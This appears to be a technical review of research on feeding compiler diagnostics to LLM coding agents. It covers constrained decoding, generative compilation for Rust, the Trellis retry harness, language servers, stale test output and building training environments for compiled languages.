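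The method needs the model's token probabilities because it has to remove one token and choose among the rest. Providers of closed models generally return only the chosen tokens, so outside developers cannot add the check to those models. The providers could build it into their own servers, as some have done to guarantee valid JSON.

### When the checker rejects valid code

The checker covers only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues used it as a fallback. They kept a model's unconstrained program if it compiled, and generated a new one under the constraint only if it didn't. Some of the gain could therefore come from the second attempt rather than from the constraint.

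In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) applied the same checker to every program, using the same six models. Correctness fell in nearly every comparison. For example, Qwen2.5 32B fell from 82.3% to 72.3% on HumanEval at the lowest randomness setting.

Much of the damage came from forward references, in which code calls a function that appears further down the file. TypeScript allows them, but the checker does not. In an exercise about counting palindromes, Gemma 2 2B, working without the constraint, wrote a program that called the function `isPalindrome` before defining it. Under the constraint, the model wrote `is`, the checker blocked the rest of the name, and the model ended up with `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests for invalid numbers. The new program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated the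 same text until it ran out of time. The real compiler accepted 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints, but the checker would have rejected 982 of them.

Biagiola and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 32B to write code that the checker accepts. This raised its score with constraints to 77.6%, still below its score without them.

They also tested a checker with no such gaps, for the syntax of TOML, a simple format for settings files. With it, Gemma 2 2B's share of exactly correct files rose from 31.3% to 48.1% and Qwen2.5 32B's from 40.3% to 41.3%, while the newer Qwen3-Coder-Next stayed at 62.5%. But even a small gap can greatly reduce accuracy if it blocks something the model nearly always writes. When the researchers changed the checker to forbid the optional space before an equals sign, Qwen3-Coder-Next's share fell to 1.9%.

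Type-constrained decoding therefore looks useful for retrying programs that failed to compile, but risky as a permanent filter. Later work has made constraints easier to specify and extended them to other properties. *ChopChop* (2025) lets developers program their own rules and uses them to enforce types in a subset of TypeScript. *AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematical solvers to block C code that might divide by zero or use a null pointer. Nobody seems to have built a constrained decoder for Rust's borrow rules, which would mean reproducing much of a compiler of over 600,000 lines.

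### Completing unfinished Rust with placeholders

Generative compilation, which some of the same researchers developed, avoids that work by leaving the checking to rustc. A small program called a sealor takes the unfinished code c and turns it into a complete program S(c). The compiler function C, described at the start of the report, then checks the result:

G(c) = C(S(c))

The output is again a verdict and a diagnostic, but now for code that the model is still writing.

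In `fmt_msg`, the variable `tag` borrows the header of a message, and `drain` then deletes that header while the borrow is live. Suppose that the model has written the two lines that do this and has just begun the next one:

```rust
    let prio = tag.
```

Before the model wrote the dot, the function could still have compiled. The letters `tag` might have been the start of a longer name, such as a function defined further down. The dot commits the program to using the variable `tag` after the call to `drain`, so no continuation can compile. The sealor keeps the finished lines and replaces the unfinished one with this:

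```rust
    &tag;
    hole_val()
}
```

It applies three rules. The first drops `let prio =`, because its value is still incomplete. The second turns `tag.` into `&tag`, which uses the variable without guessing what would follow the dot. The third adds `hole_val()`, a placeholder that fits any type, and closes the function. The placeholder satisfies the `String` return type without causing an error of its own.

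rustc rejects the sealed program with a borrow error. The software moves the error's markers onto the matching places in the model's own text and interrupts the model. It then shows the model the unfinished code with the message, and generation starts again. This time the model makes `tag` a copy of the header. It would make the same repair after an ordinary compile, but the message now arrives four and a half lines earlier. Constrained decoding could only have blocked the dot. The model would have had to continue with some other name beginning with "tag", and it could not have gone back to the line that needed to change.

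Other constructs need similar rules. If a function call is unfinished, the sealor gets the function's number of arguments from rustc and fills in the missing ones with placeholders. If the model has written only the first branch of an `if`, the sealor adds a second branch that stops the program, because rustc does not require such a branch to produce a value. The checks run while the model keeps writing. When one check ends, the next starts on the latest text, so the model may write a few unnecessary tokens before an error stops it.

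### Completeness and soundness

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues define two properties that a sealor can have. Let L be the set of programs that compile, and let cw be the unfinished code c followed by some continuation w.

- **Completeness:** if some cw is in L, then S(c) is in L. The tool never rejects code that the model could still finish successfully.
- **Soundness:** if S(c) is in L, then some cw is in L. The tool never accepts code that has already reached a dead end.

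For a language with rules as rich as Rust's, no method can guarantee both catching every error and accepting all valid code. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues prioritize completeness (accepting all valid code) because a false rejection makes the model throw away good code, whereas a later check can still catch a missed error. Constrained decoding prioritizes catching errors instead, because it cannot take back a token once it has accepted it.

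The researchers used the proof checker Lean to prove that their sealor for a small model of Rust is always complete. It is also sound whenever the language model has just finished a statement. For full Rust, they argue for completeness one feature at a time but give no formal proof.

### Gains over waiting for the whole file

The experiment used the same models, Rust tasks and limits on attempts as the researchers' test of post-generation feedback, so extra attempts cannot explain the gains. The limit was 15 attempts for a library task and 20 for a translation. With generative compilation, up to 10 of the attempts at each task could be restarts partway through a file, and the rest used ordinary feedback on complete files.

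| Average over models and tasks | Post-generation feedback | Generative compilation |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that fail to compile | 20.7% | 13.1% |
| Outputs that pass the tests | 59.5% | 63.0% |
| Diagnostics per report | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Time added, compared with no feedback | 233 s | 135 s |

The gain in correctness was uneven. Kimi K2.7 Code's share of correct programs rose from 39.9% to 53.9% on the translations, and GLM 5.2's rose from 53.3% to 71.7% on the library tasks. These two results account for about two-thirds of the average gain, and the other 12 combinations of model and task improved by an average of only 1.3 points. The share of Claude Opus 4.8's library programs that compiled rose from 93.3% to 100%, but the share that were correct rose only from 85.0% to 86.7%, or one more program out of 60.

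The reports are smaller because generative compilation catches errors early. In a finished file, one mistake can cause further errors in the later code that builds on it. When the researchers replayed faulty files, generative compilation typically reported an error 3 lines after its source, compared with 89 lines for a check of the finished file. On average, generative compilation reported the error a third of the way through the file.

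In one library task, Claude Opus 4.8 was writing a 32-line function to validate security certificates. On the fourth line, it stored a reference to a temporary value that Rust would discard at the end of the statement. rustc reported error E0716 and suggested keeping the value alive longer. The model restarted, saved the value in a separate variable and completed the function correctly. With post-generation feedback, it would have seen the error only after writing the rest of the file.

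Early checks save the most time for models that need many attempts. The average time per translation fell from 879 to 357 seconds for Qwen 3.5 9B, but Claude Opus 4.8 took about 2 seconds longer than with feedback after generation.

### Rolling back an agent's edit

Trellis checks code as an agent edits a repository. Du and colleagues designed it because the repairs they had measured were usually small. They modified tsc and Clang, a compiler for C and C++, to accept code piece by piece. When the agent calls a tool to edit a file, Trellis passes the new text to the compiler while the model is still writing.

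The modified compiler marks boundaries, places where the model could sensibly restart, such as the end of a statement. At some boundaries, Trellis also saves a checkpoint, a copy of the compiler's state. The compiler can then resume from the checkpoint after a retry instead of processing the whole file again.

The compiler is supposed to report an error only when no further text in the file could remove it. Each error comes with the last position from which the model could still avoid it by writing something different. That position may differ from where the error appears. For example, an unused variable causes an error at its definition, but the model can prevent the error by using the variable later.

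Du and colleagues illustrate the process with a case based on one of their agent's runs. The model is adding a function to a C++ file and writes the word `iterator` twice at the start of a loop on line 128. Clang reports the error, and Trellis restarts the model from a boundary within that line. Clang resumes from a checkpoint just after the function's declaration on line 122 and rereads the text in between. The model's next attempt compiles.

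Before a retry, Trellis inserts a code comment with a warning about the latest error. It also blocks the last token of continuations that have already failed, so the model does not repeat them.

### Deciding when to stop retrying

Retries use tokens too, so Trellis compares their expected cost with the cost of leaving the repair to the agent. For each boundary b, it estimates the probability p that a retry will succeed and the average number of tokens c that a retry will use. It also estimates H, the number of tokens the agent would need to fix the error itself. The expected cost of retrying from b is:

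Q(b) = c + (1 − p) × V

Here V is the expected cost after a failed retry, when Trellis can either try again or hand the error to the agent. Trellis stops retrying when Q(b) is at least H for every boundary. Each failure at a boundary lowers the estimate of p there and, to a lesser extent, at the others.

Suppose a retry uses 200 tokens and works one time in four. A successful repair then takes about 800 tokens on average, which is worthwhile if the agent would otherwise need 2,000. If several failures lower the estimate to one in twenty, a success would take about 4,000 tokens, and Trellis should stop retrying. These figures are illustrative, and the real calculation also allows for new errors a retry might cause.

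When Trellis stops, it normally applies the edit and adds the remaining errors to the tool's reply. But it does not apply edits that introduce a syntax error, because syntax errors can make later diagnostics unreliable.

Trellis also has to allow some errors. If an agent adds a parameter to a function, existing calls further down the file will cause errors until the agent updates them. Trellis therefore allows errors that existed before the edit, as well as errors outside the edited text that involve a name appearing in that text.

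### More code compiles, but few more tasks succeed

Du and colleagues tested Trellis on 318 issues from C, C++ and TypeScript projects, with five runs per issue. Each cell shows the result with the ordinary OpenCode harness, then with Trellis:

| Measure | Nemotron 3 30B | Nemotron 3 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited files that compile | 84.4% → 94.9% | 88.4% → 93.9% | 96.3% → 98.9% |
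| Projects that build | 66.2% → 73.5% | 71.6% → 75.1% | 77.8% → 79.5% |
| Tests that pass | 61.2% → 68.0% | 65.8% → 68.9% | 73.4% → 75.4% |
| Tasks resolved | 11.2% → 12.6% | 21.6% → 21.6% | 31.3% → 32.6% |

All the gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, but none of the changes in resolve rate are. With the ordinary harness, Nemotron 3 30B resolved only about 17% of the tasks whose projects built. At that rate, the extra successful builds would add about 1.2 points to its resolve rate, close to the 1.4 points observed. The effect may be real but too small for the experiment to detect.

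Trellis increased output tokens by about 6% for Nemotron 3 30B and by 1–2% for the other two models. Nemotron 3 30B's average time per task also rose, from 2.8 to 3.4 minutes, because this small model writes faster than the compiler can check its code. When the researchers compared the harnesses at equal token budgets, Trellis still did better at nearly every budget for the Nemotron models, so extra tokens do not explain their gains.

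An ablation, a test with one part of the system switched off, shows what the retries add. Du and colleagues took moments from Nemotron 3 30B's earlier runs at which Trellis had begun to retry. They resumed each one five times with retries and five times with only the compiler's diagnostics:

| Measure | Diagnostics only | Diagnostics and retries |
|---|---|---|
| Edited files that compile | 73.9% | 81.8% |
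| Projects that build | 52.1% | 57.4% |
| Tests that pass | 49.4% | 52.3% |
| Tasks resolved | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| Time | 151 s | 199 s |

Retries got more code to compile than diagnostics alone, but they did not raise the resolve rate. They used about 1,400 extra tokens, which were wasted whenever Trellis stopped retrying and left the error for the agent to fix. Because the agent received early diagnostics in both conditions, the ablation doesn't show how much those diagnostics help by themselves.

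### What the methods require and what they see late

| | Type-constrained decoding | Generative compilation | Trellis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages tested | TypeScript | Rust | C, C++, TypeScript |
| Access to the model | Token probabilities | Text as the model writes it | Control over how the model picks tokens |
| Work for the language | New checker, about 11,000 lines | Sealor, about 5,000 lines | About 3,500 changed lines per compiler |
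| Response to an error | Pick another token | Show the message and restart | Retry from a boundary, then show the message |

Generative compilation is the only one of the three that outside developers can use with closed models such as Claude and GPT, because it needs only a service that sends text as the model produces it. None of the three has been adapted to Java.

Type-constrained decoding must accept or reject each token as it is generated, even if a missing function might be defined later. Generative compilation holds back such errors in case the definition appears, so most of the errors it reports late are unknown names, imports and methods. These were also the most common errors when agents fixed issues in Rust projects, so generative compilation might have less of an advantage there than on the experiment's tasks. However, an agent that makes short edits wouldn't have to wait long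 for the late errors.

Trellis's modified tsc holds back some errors until a function or class is complete, but it reports a missing member immediately. These reports are occasionally wrong, because TypeScript allows a later declaration to add members to an existing class. Waiting for every such declaration, however, would delay many useful errors. In a test on 2,565 real files, Trellis wrongly rejected two.

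Trellis checks the file that the agent is editing, so if a change causes an error in another file, the error may not appear until the agent edits that other file or builds the project. Trellis also misses the 5–10% of file changes that agents make through shell commands it cannot interpret.

### Does the benefit shrink for stronger models?

Stronger models gain less from Trellis because they make fewer compile errors. The share of files that compiled rose by over 10 percentage points for Nemotron 3 30B but by under 3 points for Gemma 4 31B, although Trellis removed about two-thirds of the compile failures for both models. The TOML experiment showed the same pattern, with a large gain for the 2-billion-parameter model and none for the model that already made almost no syntax errors.

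The results for generative compilation are less regular because the model must also be able to use the error message. Qwen 3.5 9B, the weakest model, often repeated the same faulty opening and needed more than 10 restarts on 40.9% of its tasks, compared with 2.1% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Its compile failure rate on the library tasks stayed at 43.3% with generative compilation. Kimi K2.7 Code and GLM 5.2 gained the most, as they still made many errors after post-generation feedback but could correct them when the message came sooner.

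Early checks removed most of Claude Opus 4.8's remaining compile failures, even on tasks chosen to be hard. But the baseline harness in that experiment compiled only after the model had written a whole file. An agent that compiles after each small edit already gets its errors fairly early, and nobody seems to have tested whether generative compilation would still help a frontier model that works this way.

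## What form of diagnostic helps an agent most?

A model seems to repair code best when the error message shows what the compiler would accept in place of the rejected code. In two small experiments, adding only the location of an error helped very little. The layout of the message seems to matter much less than its content. Neither experiment used real issues in Java, TypeScript or Rust, so the findings are mainly useful as ideas to test in those languages.

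### Naming what would be accepted

The most direct test is in Ray and Goyal's *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026). They built VeriHarness, a harness in which ordinary code checks each answer and controls what feedback the model receives. Their main test used a text game rather than a programming task. The model had four attempts to write a plan of up to four commands that completed a short quest across three rooms.

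In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the game rejected the second command. The original error gave only the position of the rejected command. The fullest feedback also named the command and listed 12 commands the game would have accepted at that point, including taking the spork from the chest. The model's next plan used the command to take the spork from the chest and won.

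| Feedback after a failed plan | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, games won of 50 | Llama 3.1 8B, games won of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original error | 14 | 8 |
| Location and rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| Location, rejected command and alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same information as a structured record | 36 | 29 |

The alternatives account for most of the improvement. Models won almost no extra games with the structured record, though they needed 7–12% fewer calls than with prose. Extra attempts did not make up for missing information in a subset of 15 games, where models that saw only the original error won no more games with eight attempts than with four.

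A compiler can rarely list every alternative. The game offers a limited set of commands at each moment, one of which may finish a two-step quest, but a programmer could write an unlimited number of expressions on a line. Some diagnostics do offer alternatives. When code uses a field that a struct does not have, rustc can list the fields that exist, and tsc suggests a similar name if it finds one. javac reports only that it cannot find the symbol, with the name and the place where it looked. A list of the real members of `FontWeight` would have supplied the missing fact to the HarmonyOS model that wrote `FontWeight.SemiBold`.

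However, a plan in the game had to win, whereas a compiler accepts any constant of the right type. That is how GPT-5's OpenSSL patch compiled with the wrong alert, and a list of valid names could make such substitutions easier. Ray and Goyal's one test on code is inconclusive because Qwen's first answers to 15 Python problems all passed the visible test, so the model never received feedback.

### The same comparison with a real compiler

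Rossi and Prestwich (2026), in *Grammar-Aware Literate Generative Mathematical Programming with Compiler-in-the-Loop*, varied the text of a compiler's messages. They asked GPT-5.4-mini to turn 80 written optimization problems, such as scheduling aircraft landings, into programs in PyOPL, a small language they had created and whose rules the model could not be expected to know. The model had up to five attempts at each problem.

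| Message after a failed compile | Programs that still failed to compile | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| "Syntax error" | 88.7% | 10.0% |
| Line number added | 87.5% | 11.2% |
| Line number, cause and how to fix it | 50.0% | 31.2% |

Giving the model the line number added one correct program out of 80, and giving it the full message added 17. Full messages also reduced the average cost per problem by about 14%, because the model needed fewer attempts. PyOPL's messages are unusually direct. For `a <= b <= c`, for example, the compiler reports that the language does not support chained comparisons and recommends splitting the line into two constraints.

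In these three conditions, the model had no other help with the language. With only "Syntax error" as feedback, a written grammar raised accuracy to 37.5% and worked examples raised it to 42.5%, so either kind of documentation helped more than full messages. When Rossi and Prestwich removed one kind of help at a time from the complete system, they found that the kinds partly duplicated each other. As with Idris, the messages probably helped so much because the model barely knew the language, so the gain would probably be smaller in TypeScript or Java.

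### Is the interface the limit?

*AI Coding Agents Need Better Compiler Remarks* (Deo, Campanoni and McMichen, 2026) argues that poor compiler messages, not the agent's ability, hold back AI-driven optimization. The paper studies optimization remarks, which explain why a compiler could not make a working program faster. The agent had to rewrite C and C++ loops so that the compiler could vectorize them, that is, make them process several array elements with one instruction.

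The experiment ran Qwen2.5-Coder 7B 100 times on each loop in a benchmark of 151 loops, and the results exclude loops that the compiler could already vectorize. At a sampling temperature of 0.8, existing remarks raised the success rate from 0.80% to 2.68% with the Clang compiler and from 2.38% to 6.95% with Intel's. These gains are large in relative terms, but the agent still failed in more than 90% of runs.

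The researchers then wrote more precise remarks by hand. For some loops, Clang had reported only "unsafe dependent memory operations in loop". In the new remark, they named the two array elements involved, gave the line and column of each, and suggested storing one of them in a temporary variable. For loops that read an element before a later step overwrites it, the new remark raised the success rate by 45 percentage points at a temperature of 0.2. For loops that read an element after an earlier step has written it, the gain was 50 points at a temperature of 0.8 but zero at 0.2. For loops in which two steps write to the same element, the gain was at most 9 points.

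These results show that a small model can use much better information than Clang normally provides. The agent's ability may also be a limit, but Deo and colleagues tested only one model, so they can't rule this out. The handwritten remarks also suggested a repair, so some of the gain may come from the advice rather than the more precise description. The researchers report that vague remarks can do harm, and in some loops the model broke the program's logic while trying to satisfy one. But the remark they single out for this slightly raised the average success rate across all the loops where it appeared.

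Rustc's borrow errors already label the conflicting lines, much like the precise remarks, so they may have less room for improvement than Clang's optimization output.

### When the reported line is not the line to change

A message can describe an error exactly and still leave out information needed to fix it. In their contest study, Nogueira and colleagues found that, for most types of compile error, models completely fixed 12–15% of cases after feedback. They fixed only 5.3% of cases for undeclared variables and about 8% for undeclared functions and incompatible parameter types. The researchers' explanation is that a model can often add an import without reading anything else, but to declare a variable correctly it has to work out how the rest of the program uses it.

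This seems to conflict with the C experiment by Kjellberg and colleagues, in which errors about undefined functions fell more than any other kind. But Kjellberg and colleagues counted errors that disappeared, whereas Nogueira and colleagues counted a repair as complete only if the program passed its tests. A model can remove an undefined-function error by writing any function with the right name, even if the program still fails its tests.

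*Verifiers in the Loop* (2026) found a similar pattern in translations from C to Rust. Its method, which checks code during generation, rescued 54.4% of the failed translations with error E0599 (a missing method). It rescued only 29–31% of those with E0433 or E0425, which typically need a change to an import or declaration above the reported line. In translations from JavaScript to TypeScript, it rescued one of 43 failures with TS2339, which tsc reports when a type lacks a property.

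### What a language server adds

An agent can look up some of this missing information with a language server, a background program that analyzes a project for an editor. Besides providing diagnostics, a language server can find a name's definition, list every reference to it, show a function's parameters and return type, and trace the function's callers. If an error reports that a `Customer` is not an `Account`, the agent can go straight to both definitions. *ReCodeAgent* (2026), a system for translating whole projects, gives its agents such tools for six languages.

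The best evidence on resolve rates covers only Python. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave two unmodified models language-server tools for navigation and tested them on the 500 real issues in SWE-bench Verified. MiniMax-M2.1's resolve rate rose from 68.4% to 70.4%, and its average number of turns fell from 82 to 77. GLM-4.7's resolve rate rose from 66.2% to 67.6%, with about three fewer turns on average. These gains amount to ten and seven more resolved issues, some of which could be due to chance.

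The researchers also trained their own 32-billion-parameter model to use the tools. It then used 23.7% fewer input tokens and 17.5% fewer turns, with almost the same resolve rate (61.0%, compared with 61.4%). Song and colleagues caution that the extra training also changed how the model worked, so the savings cannot be attributed to the tools alone.

*Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (Xu, 2026) compared language-server queries with grep, a basic text search, using three Claude models. When the task was to find which file of a Python library an issue concerned, Claude Opus 4.8 used 6% more tokens with the language server, and Sonnet 4.6 used 118% more. Only Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three, used fewer tokens (26%). The issues usually named the function involved, so a text search found it quickly.

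The language server did better than grep when Opus had to list every call to a function. In the Python library, all the calls Opus reported with the language server were real, compared with 76% with grep, though the language server used 19% more tokens. Both methods missed about a third of the real calls. Xu also tested two TypeScript projects. In `remeda`, which has distinctive function names, grep produced no false matches and the language server brought no benefit. In `hono`, where names such as `html` and `stream` also appear in comments and strings, only 51% of the calls the agent reported with grep were real. The language server improved accuracy considerably there and used 12% fewer tokens. The ambiguity of the names seems to have mattered more than the programming language.

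Grep was better than a language server for renaming functions across several Python files. It succeeded every time, while the language server succeeded 67% of the time when it returned only locations and 83% when it also returned the surrounding lines. But Xu's check also counted old names left in comments as failures, though a compiler would ignore them. In TypeScript, Java or Rust, a missed call would usually cause a compile error that shows the agent where it is, so missing a reference should be less serious than in Python.

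A language server can also return an incomplete list without warning. When Xu asked for the references to one Python function before the server had loaded the other files, the server returned one result instead of 14. For a TypeScript function used in 108 files, the list was also incomplete until the server finished indexing the project about ten seconds later. These tests are small, with six or fewer tasks of each kind per project, and neither Xu nor Song and colleagues tested Java or Rust.

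### Which errors to show

A failed build can return hundreds of diagnostics, so a harness needs a rule for how many to pass to the model. The clearest ablation dates from 2023 and tested RustAssistant, a tool that gave the model one error at a time, then worked only on new errors caused by the attempted fix. If it could not clear that group, it restored the project and moved on to another error. Deligiannis and colleagues compared this with picking errors at random from the full list, using GPT-3.5 and the best of five candidate fixes at each step. Without grouping, failed repairs led to more and more changes and new errors, and the share of errors fixed fell from 55.0% to 14.0%, but the share of commits that compiled fell only from 35.7% to 32.4%.

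Grouping therefore mainly limited the damage in projects that the tool could not fully repair. The comparison doesn't show that an agent should see only one error, because the version without grouping also lost the ability to undo a failed group. *Mitigating Implicit Inconsistencies in Patch Porting* (2026) asks the model to fix all the errors from one changed definition together. Both designs are meant to repair errors with a common cause together, which seems more useful than a fixed limit on the number of errors.

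Some current harnesses show only the errors that an edit introduced. Nous Research's *Language Server Protocol (LSP)*, the documentation for its Hermes agent, describes a quick syntax check after each edit, followed, if the syntax is valid, by a language-server check that shows the agent only new errors. This filtering would have helped in the Proton Mail case, where 31 unrelated type errors surrounded the one that mattered. To compare errors before and after an edit, a harness needs to ignore line numbers, since adding a line moves everything below it. RustAssistant compared the error code, message and file name instead.

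Filtering by file is riskier, because an edit can cause errors in files that the agent has not opened. Cutting the output at a fixed length can also hide errors caused by the edit, because they may come after older ones. There seem to be no published ablations of either choice in a current harness.

The evidence on suggested fixes is also thin. Clippy, Rust's style checker, can apply some of its suggestions automatically. In Deligiannis and colleagues' test, this fixed 31.5% of 346 warnings, while GPT-4 fixed 74.9%. A harness could apply the safe suggestions without using tokens and leave the rest to the model. GPT-4 did not always follow suggestions. In one case, rustc suggested restricting a single method to types of known size, which the project's developers later did, but GPT-4 restricted the whole trait. Its version also compiled, and the researchers judged that it would behave the same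 when run.

### Automatic checks or checks on request

An automatic check shows the agent errors it would not have looked for. Du and colleagues, for example, found broken files that agents had never compiled. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of agents repairing rule violations, found that 14% of the Rust changes it had scored as successful repairs did not compile. The agents had worked without a compiler and had broken Rust's thread-safety rules or called functions that did not exist.

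Harnesses differ in how they provide diagnostics. According to OpenOxide's *LSP Diagnostics*, which examines the source code of several agents, OpenCode can collect diagnostics after every edit and return only the errors, while OpenAI's Codex leaves checking to the user or to commands the agent runs. Anthropic's *TypeScript LSP* describes a Claude Code plugin that users can ask to check a file for type errors.

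Kiro, Amazon's coding environment, gives its agent a diagnostics tool that it can choose to call. Kiro's *Are AI coding agents actually getting better?* counted 406,000 such calls in about 1.5 million conversations between January and June 2026, or roughly one for every four conversations. Some of those conversations may have involved no code changes, so this ratio does not show how often the agent skipped a useful check. When Amazon first added the tool, the agent ran 29% fewer commands, mainly because it ran fewer builds and tests. That figure compares several days of use before and after the change, so differences in the work or the users could explain part of the drop.

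Checking after every edit has drawbacks too. Ronacher found that it used more context, and a change that covers several files will cause temporary errors until the agent finishes it. A sensible compromise might be to check automatically when the agent finishes a group of related edits and again before it submits the patch, but no one has tested this in a controlled experiment.

### Outdated output

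A correct diagnostic becomes misleading once the agent has fixed the error, because the old message stays in its context. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) tested this in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, using short Python functions and test output. They gave a model a correct function and a report of failures from an earlier, faulty version, presented as if it described the current code. The model could return the function unchanged. They did five runs on each of 27 functions, or 135 runs for each kind of report.

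| Report given with a correct function | Runs in which Qwen2.5 14B broke it |
|---|---|
| Current test output | 4 |
| No test result | 10 |
| Unrelated text of the same length | 17 |
| Outdated test output | 34 |

In one task, the correct function shifted each letter by four places, while the earlier version had shifted it by 12. When the smaller Qwen2.5 7B was given the outdated report, it changed the four back to 12 in all five runs. Unrelated text also did harm, so part of the effect may come from giving the model extra text. The difference between outdated and current output was statistically significant, but the difference between outdated output and unrelated text was not.

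Gao and colleagues propose labeling each result with a fingerprint of the code that produced it and rejecting the result if the code has since changed. They tested a harness that combined this rule with extra tests and saved copies of working code. It prevented all 13 cases in which the ordinary loop broke a correct function, but it reduced successful repairs of faulty functions from 100 to 93 out of 135. They found no significant effects in further experiments on 24 bugs in real Python projects, partly because the agents completed few of the tasks.

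The same problem could arise with compile errors, though the study did not test them. An old borrow error might lead an agent to add a second, unnecessary copy of a value, or an old line number might send it to the wrong function. To avoid this, a harness can rerun the compiler and replace the earlier list of errors instead of adding to it. With a language server, it also has to wait for results that match the latest edit. The protocol allows a server to include the file's version number with its diagnostics, so the harness can discard any for an older version.

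## How should training environments for compiled languages be built?

A training environment for a compiled language needs a project that already builds and hidden tests that compile against any correct patch. The usual method for creating Python tasks doesn't guarantee either. There is also fairly good evidence that agents do worse in other languages if they train only on Python or only on successful attempts.

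A training environment contains a project at a particular commit, an issue to resolve, tools, and hidden tests that grade the attempt. Developers run a model on thousands of these tasks, then train a model to imitate the recorded attempts (supervised fine-tuning) or reward the attempts that pass the tests (reinforcement learning).

### Why the Python recipe breaks

Builders usually make tasks the way Rust-SWE-bench does, by running a past change's tests before and after the human fix. Tests that fail before the fix and pass after it (fail-to-pass tests) show whether an agent's patch resolves the issue. Tests that pass both times (pass-to-pass tests) show whether the patch breaks anything else.

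In Rust and Java, one unknown name in a test can stop hundreds of unrelated tests from running. Rust's standard test command compiles all the selected tests before it runs any of them, and Maven compiles all of a Java module's tests in one step. In Python, a test that calls a missing function usually fails alone, because Python looks up the name only when it reaches that line. However, importing a missing name at the top of a Python test file stops the whole file. In TypeScript, the effect varies by project, because many test runners strip out the types without checking them.

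*Kozuchi Agent* reports that the same agent, running the same 27-billion-parameter model, resolved 74.8% of 500 Python tasks but only 32.0% of 128 Java tasks. The two sets differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the language. In about a quarter of the Java failures, the test results were missing, as mentioned earlier. Either a failed build or a fault in the test setup would cause this. An environment should record "the tests did not build" separately from "the tests failed", so its builders can tell which tasks need attention.

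### A correct patch that fails

Suppose that a small Rust library, `timefmt`, has a function `format_minutes` that turns the number 5 into the text "5m". An issue asks for the reverse, a function that reads "5m" and returns 5. The agent adds this:

```rust
pub fn read_minutes(text: &str) -> Option<u32> {
    text.strip_suffix('m')?.parse().ok()
}
```

The function does what the issue asks. But the human developer had called it `parse_minutes`, so the hidden test file looks like this:

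```rust
use timefmt::{format_minutes, parse_minutes};

#[test]
fn formats() {
    assert_eq!(format_minutes(5), "5m");
}

#[test]
fn parses() {
    assert_eq!(parse_minutes("5m"), Some(5));
}
```

The compiler cannot find `parse_minutes`, so neither test runs. Both tests count as failures, even though the agent added the new feature and did not break the old one.

The same failure also causes tests to be mislabelled while the task is being built. When the builders run this file against the old code, it does not compile, so both tests count as failures. Both pass after the human fix, so `formats` is labelled a fail-to-pass test even though the function it checks never changed.

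In Rust-SWE-bench, Xiang and colleagues count compile errors as test failures, which may explain why its tasks have 96.5 fail-to-pass tests on average but a median of 5 and a maximum of 1,733. If one new import stops a package with a thousand tests from building, the task gains about a thousand fail-to-pass tests. This explanation is an inference, since a few changes that really affected hundreds of tests would produce the same pattern.

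Builders can separate the two kinds of test by also running the project's original tests on its original code. In the example, `formats` passes in that run, so it belongs with the pass-to-pass tests. The agent's patch would still fail, but builders would know which tests check the fix.

### Telling the agent what the tests expect

Benchmarks deal with unknown names either by leaving out the tasks they make unfair or by giving the agent more information. Rust-SWE-bench leaves these tasks out through manual review, but this kind of review can also favor small changes, as in SWE-bench Multilingual.

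SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, takes the second approach and describes the new functions and classes that its tests call. The C-to-Rust translation tasks described earlier go further and give the model a skeleton containing every function signature.

For a compiled language, the description has to include types as well as names. If the agent had chosen the right name but returned a `Result` instead of an `Option`, the test file would still not compile. One line is enough here:

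```rust
pub fn parse_minutes(text: &str) -> Option<u32>
```

Stating the interface seems the better choice for training, because a task that rejects correct patches teaches the model to avoid good solutions. It also lets builders keep larger tasks, which often add new functions. However, it gives away part of the design, and an agent that always receives the interface gets less practice at choosing one.

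Builders can also check automatically for interfaces missing from the task description. If several independent patches all fail because the test files use the same undefined name, the description probably needs to mention it.

### Getting a first test to build

Before fixing an issue, an agent usually writes a test to try to reproduce it. Xiang and colleagues re-ran the agents' reproduction tests in a container and checked the output by hand. Even the best combination, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 3.7, failed to reproduce the issue in 44.5% of the tasks.

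| Why reproduction failed | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Dependencies set up wrongly | 52.5% |
| Test did not exercise the reported behavior | 35.5% |
| Test did not compile | 12.0% |

The dependency failures involved mistakes in `Cargo.toml`, the file that lists what a Rust package needs, or wrong paths between packages in the same project. These failures and the tests that did not compile make up nearly two-thirds of the failures, so in about 29% of all tasks, build problems held up the agent before it could learn anything about the bug.

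When Xiang and colleagues removed the reproduction stage, the agent's resolve rate fell by 42%. This must be a relative drop, to about 12%, since the agent originally resolved only 21.2% of the tasks. The agent still resolved some tasks without the reproduction stage, which suggests the researchers are wrong to conclude that an agent cannot resolve an issue it fails to reproduce. But reproduction clearly helps. Once the agent had a working test, it re-ran the test an average of 4.7 times to check its patches and gather information.

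The researchers' own agent, RustForger, avoids much of the setup problem by creating a new, empty Rust package outside the project and listing the project as a local dependency. The agent writes its test in the new package, so the test doesn't have to fit into the project's build configuration. RustForger did better than the existing agents, but it also has a tool for tracing which functions run, so the separate package may not account for the whole gain.

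A training environment could include such a package from the start, along with a command known to build it, so that the agent spends more of its budget on the bug. But agents in real projects often have to do this setup themselves, so a sensible training set might include both prepared and unprepared environments. Current models may also find the setup easier than Claude Sonnet 3.7 did.

### Fixing the compiler and the dependencies

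An old commit may not build with a new compiler. Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 7.0* (2026) describes several changes that could cause this. Strict checking is now on by default, so a project that relied on the old default may get many new errors. The compiler now rejects some older settings, such as `baseUrl`, which many projects used to shorten their import paths. It also no longer automatically loads every installed package of global type declarations, so it may not recognize the names provided by the test framework in a project that relied on this.

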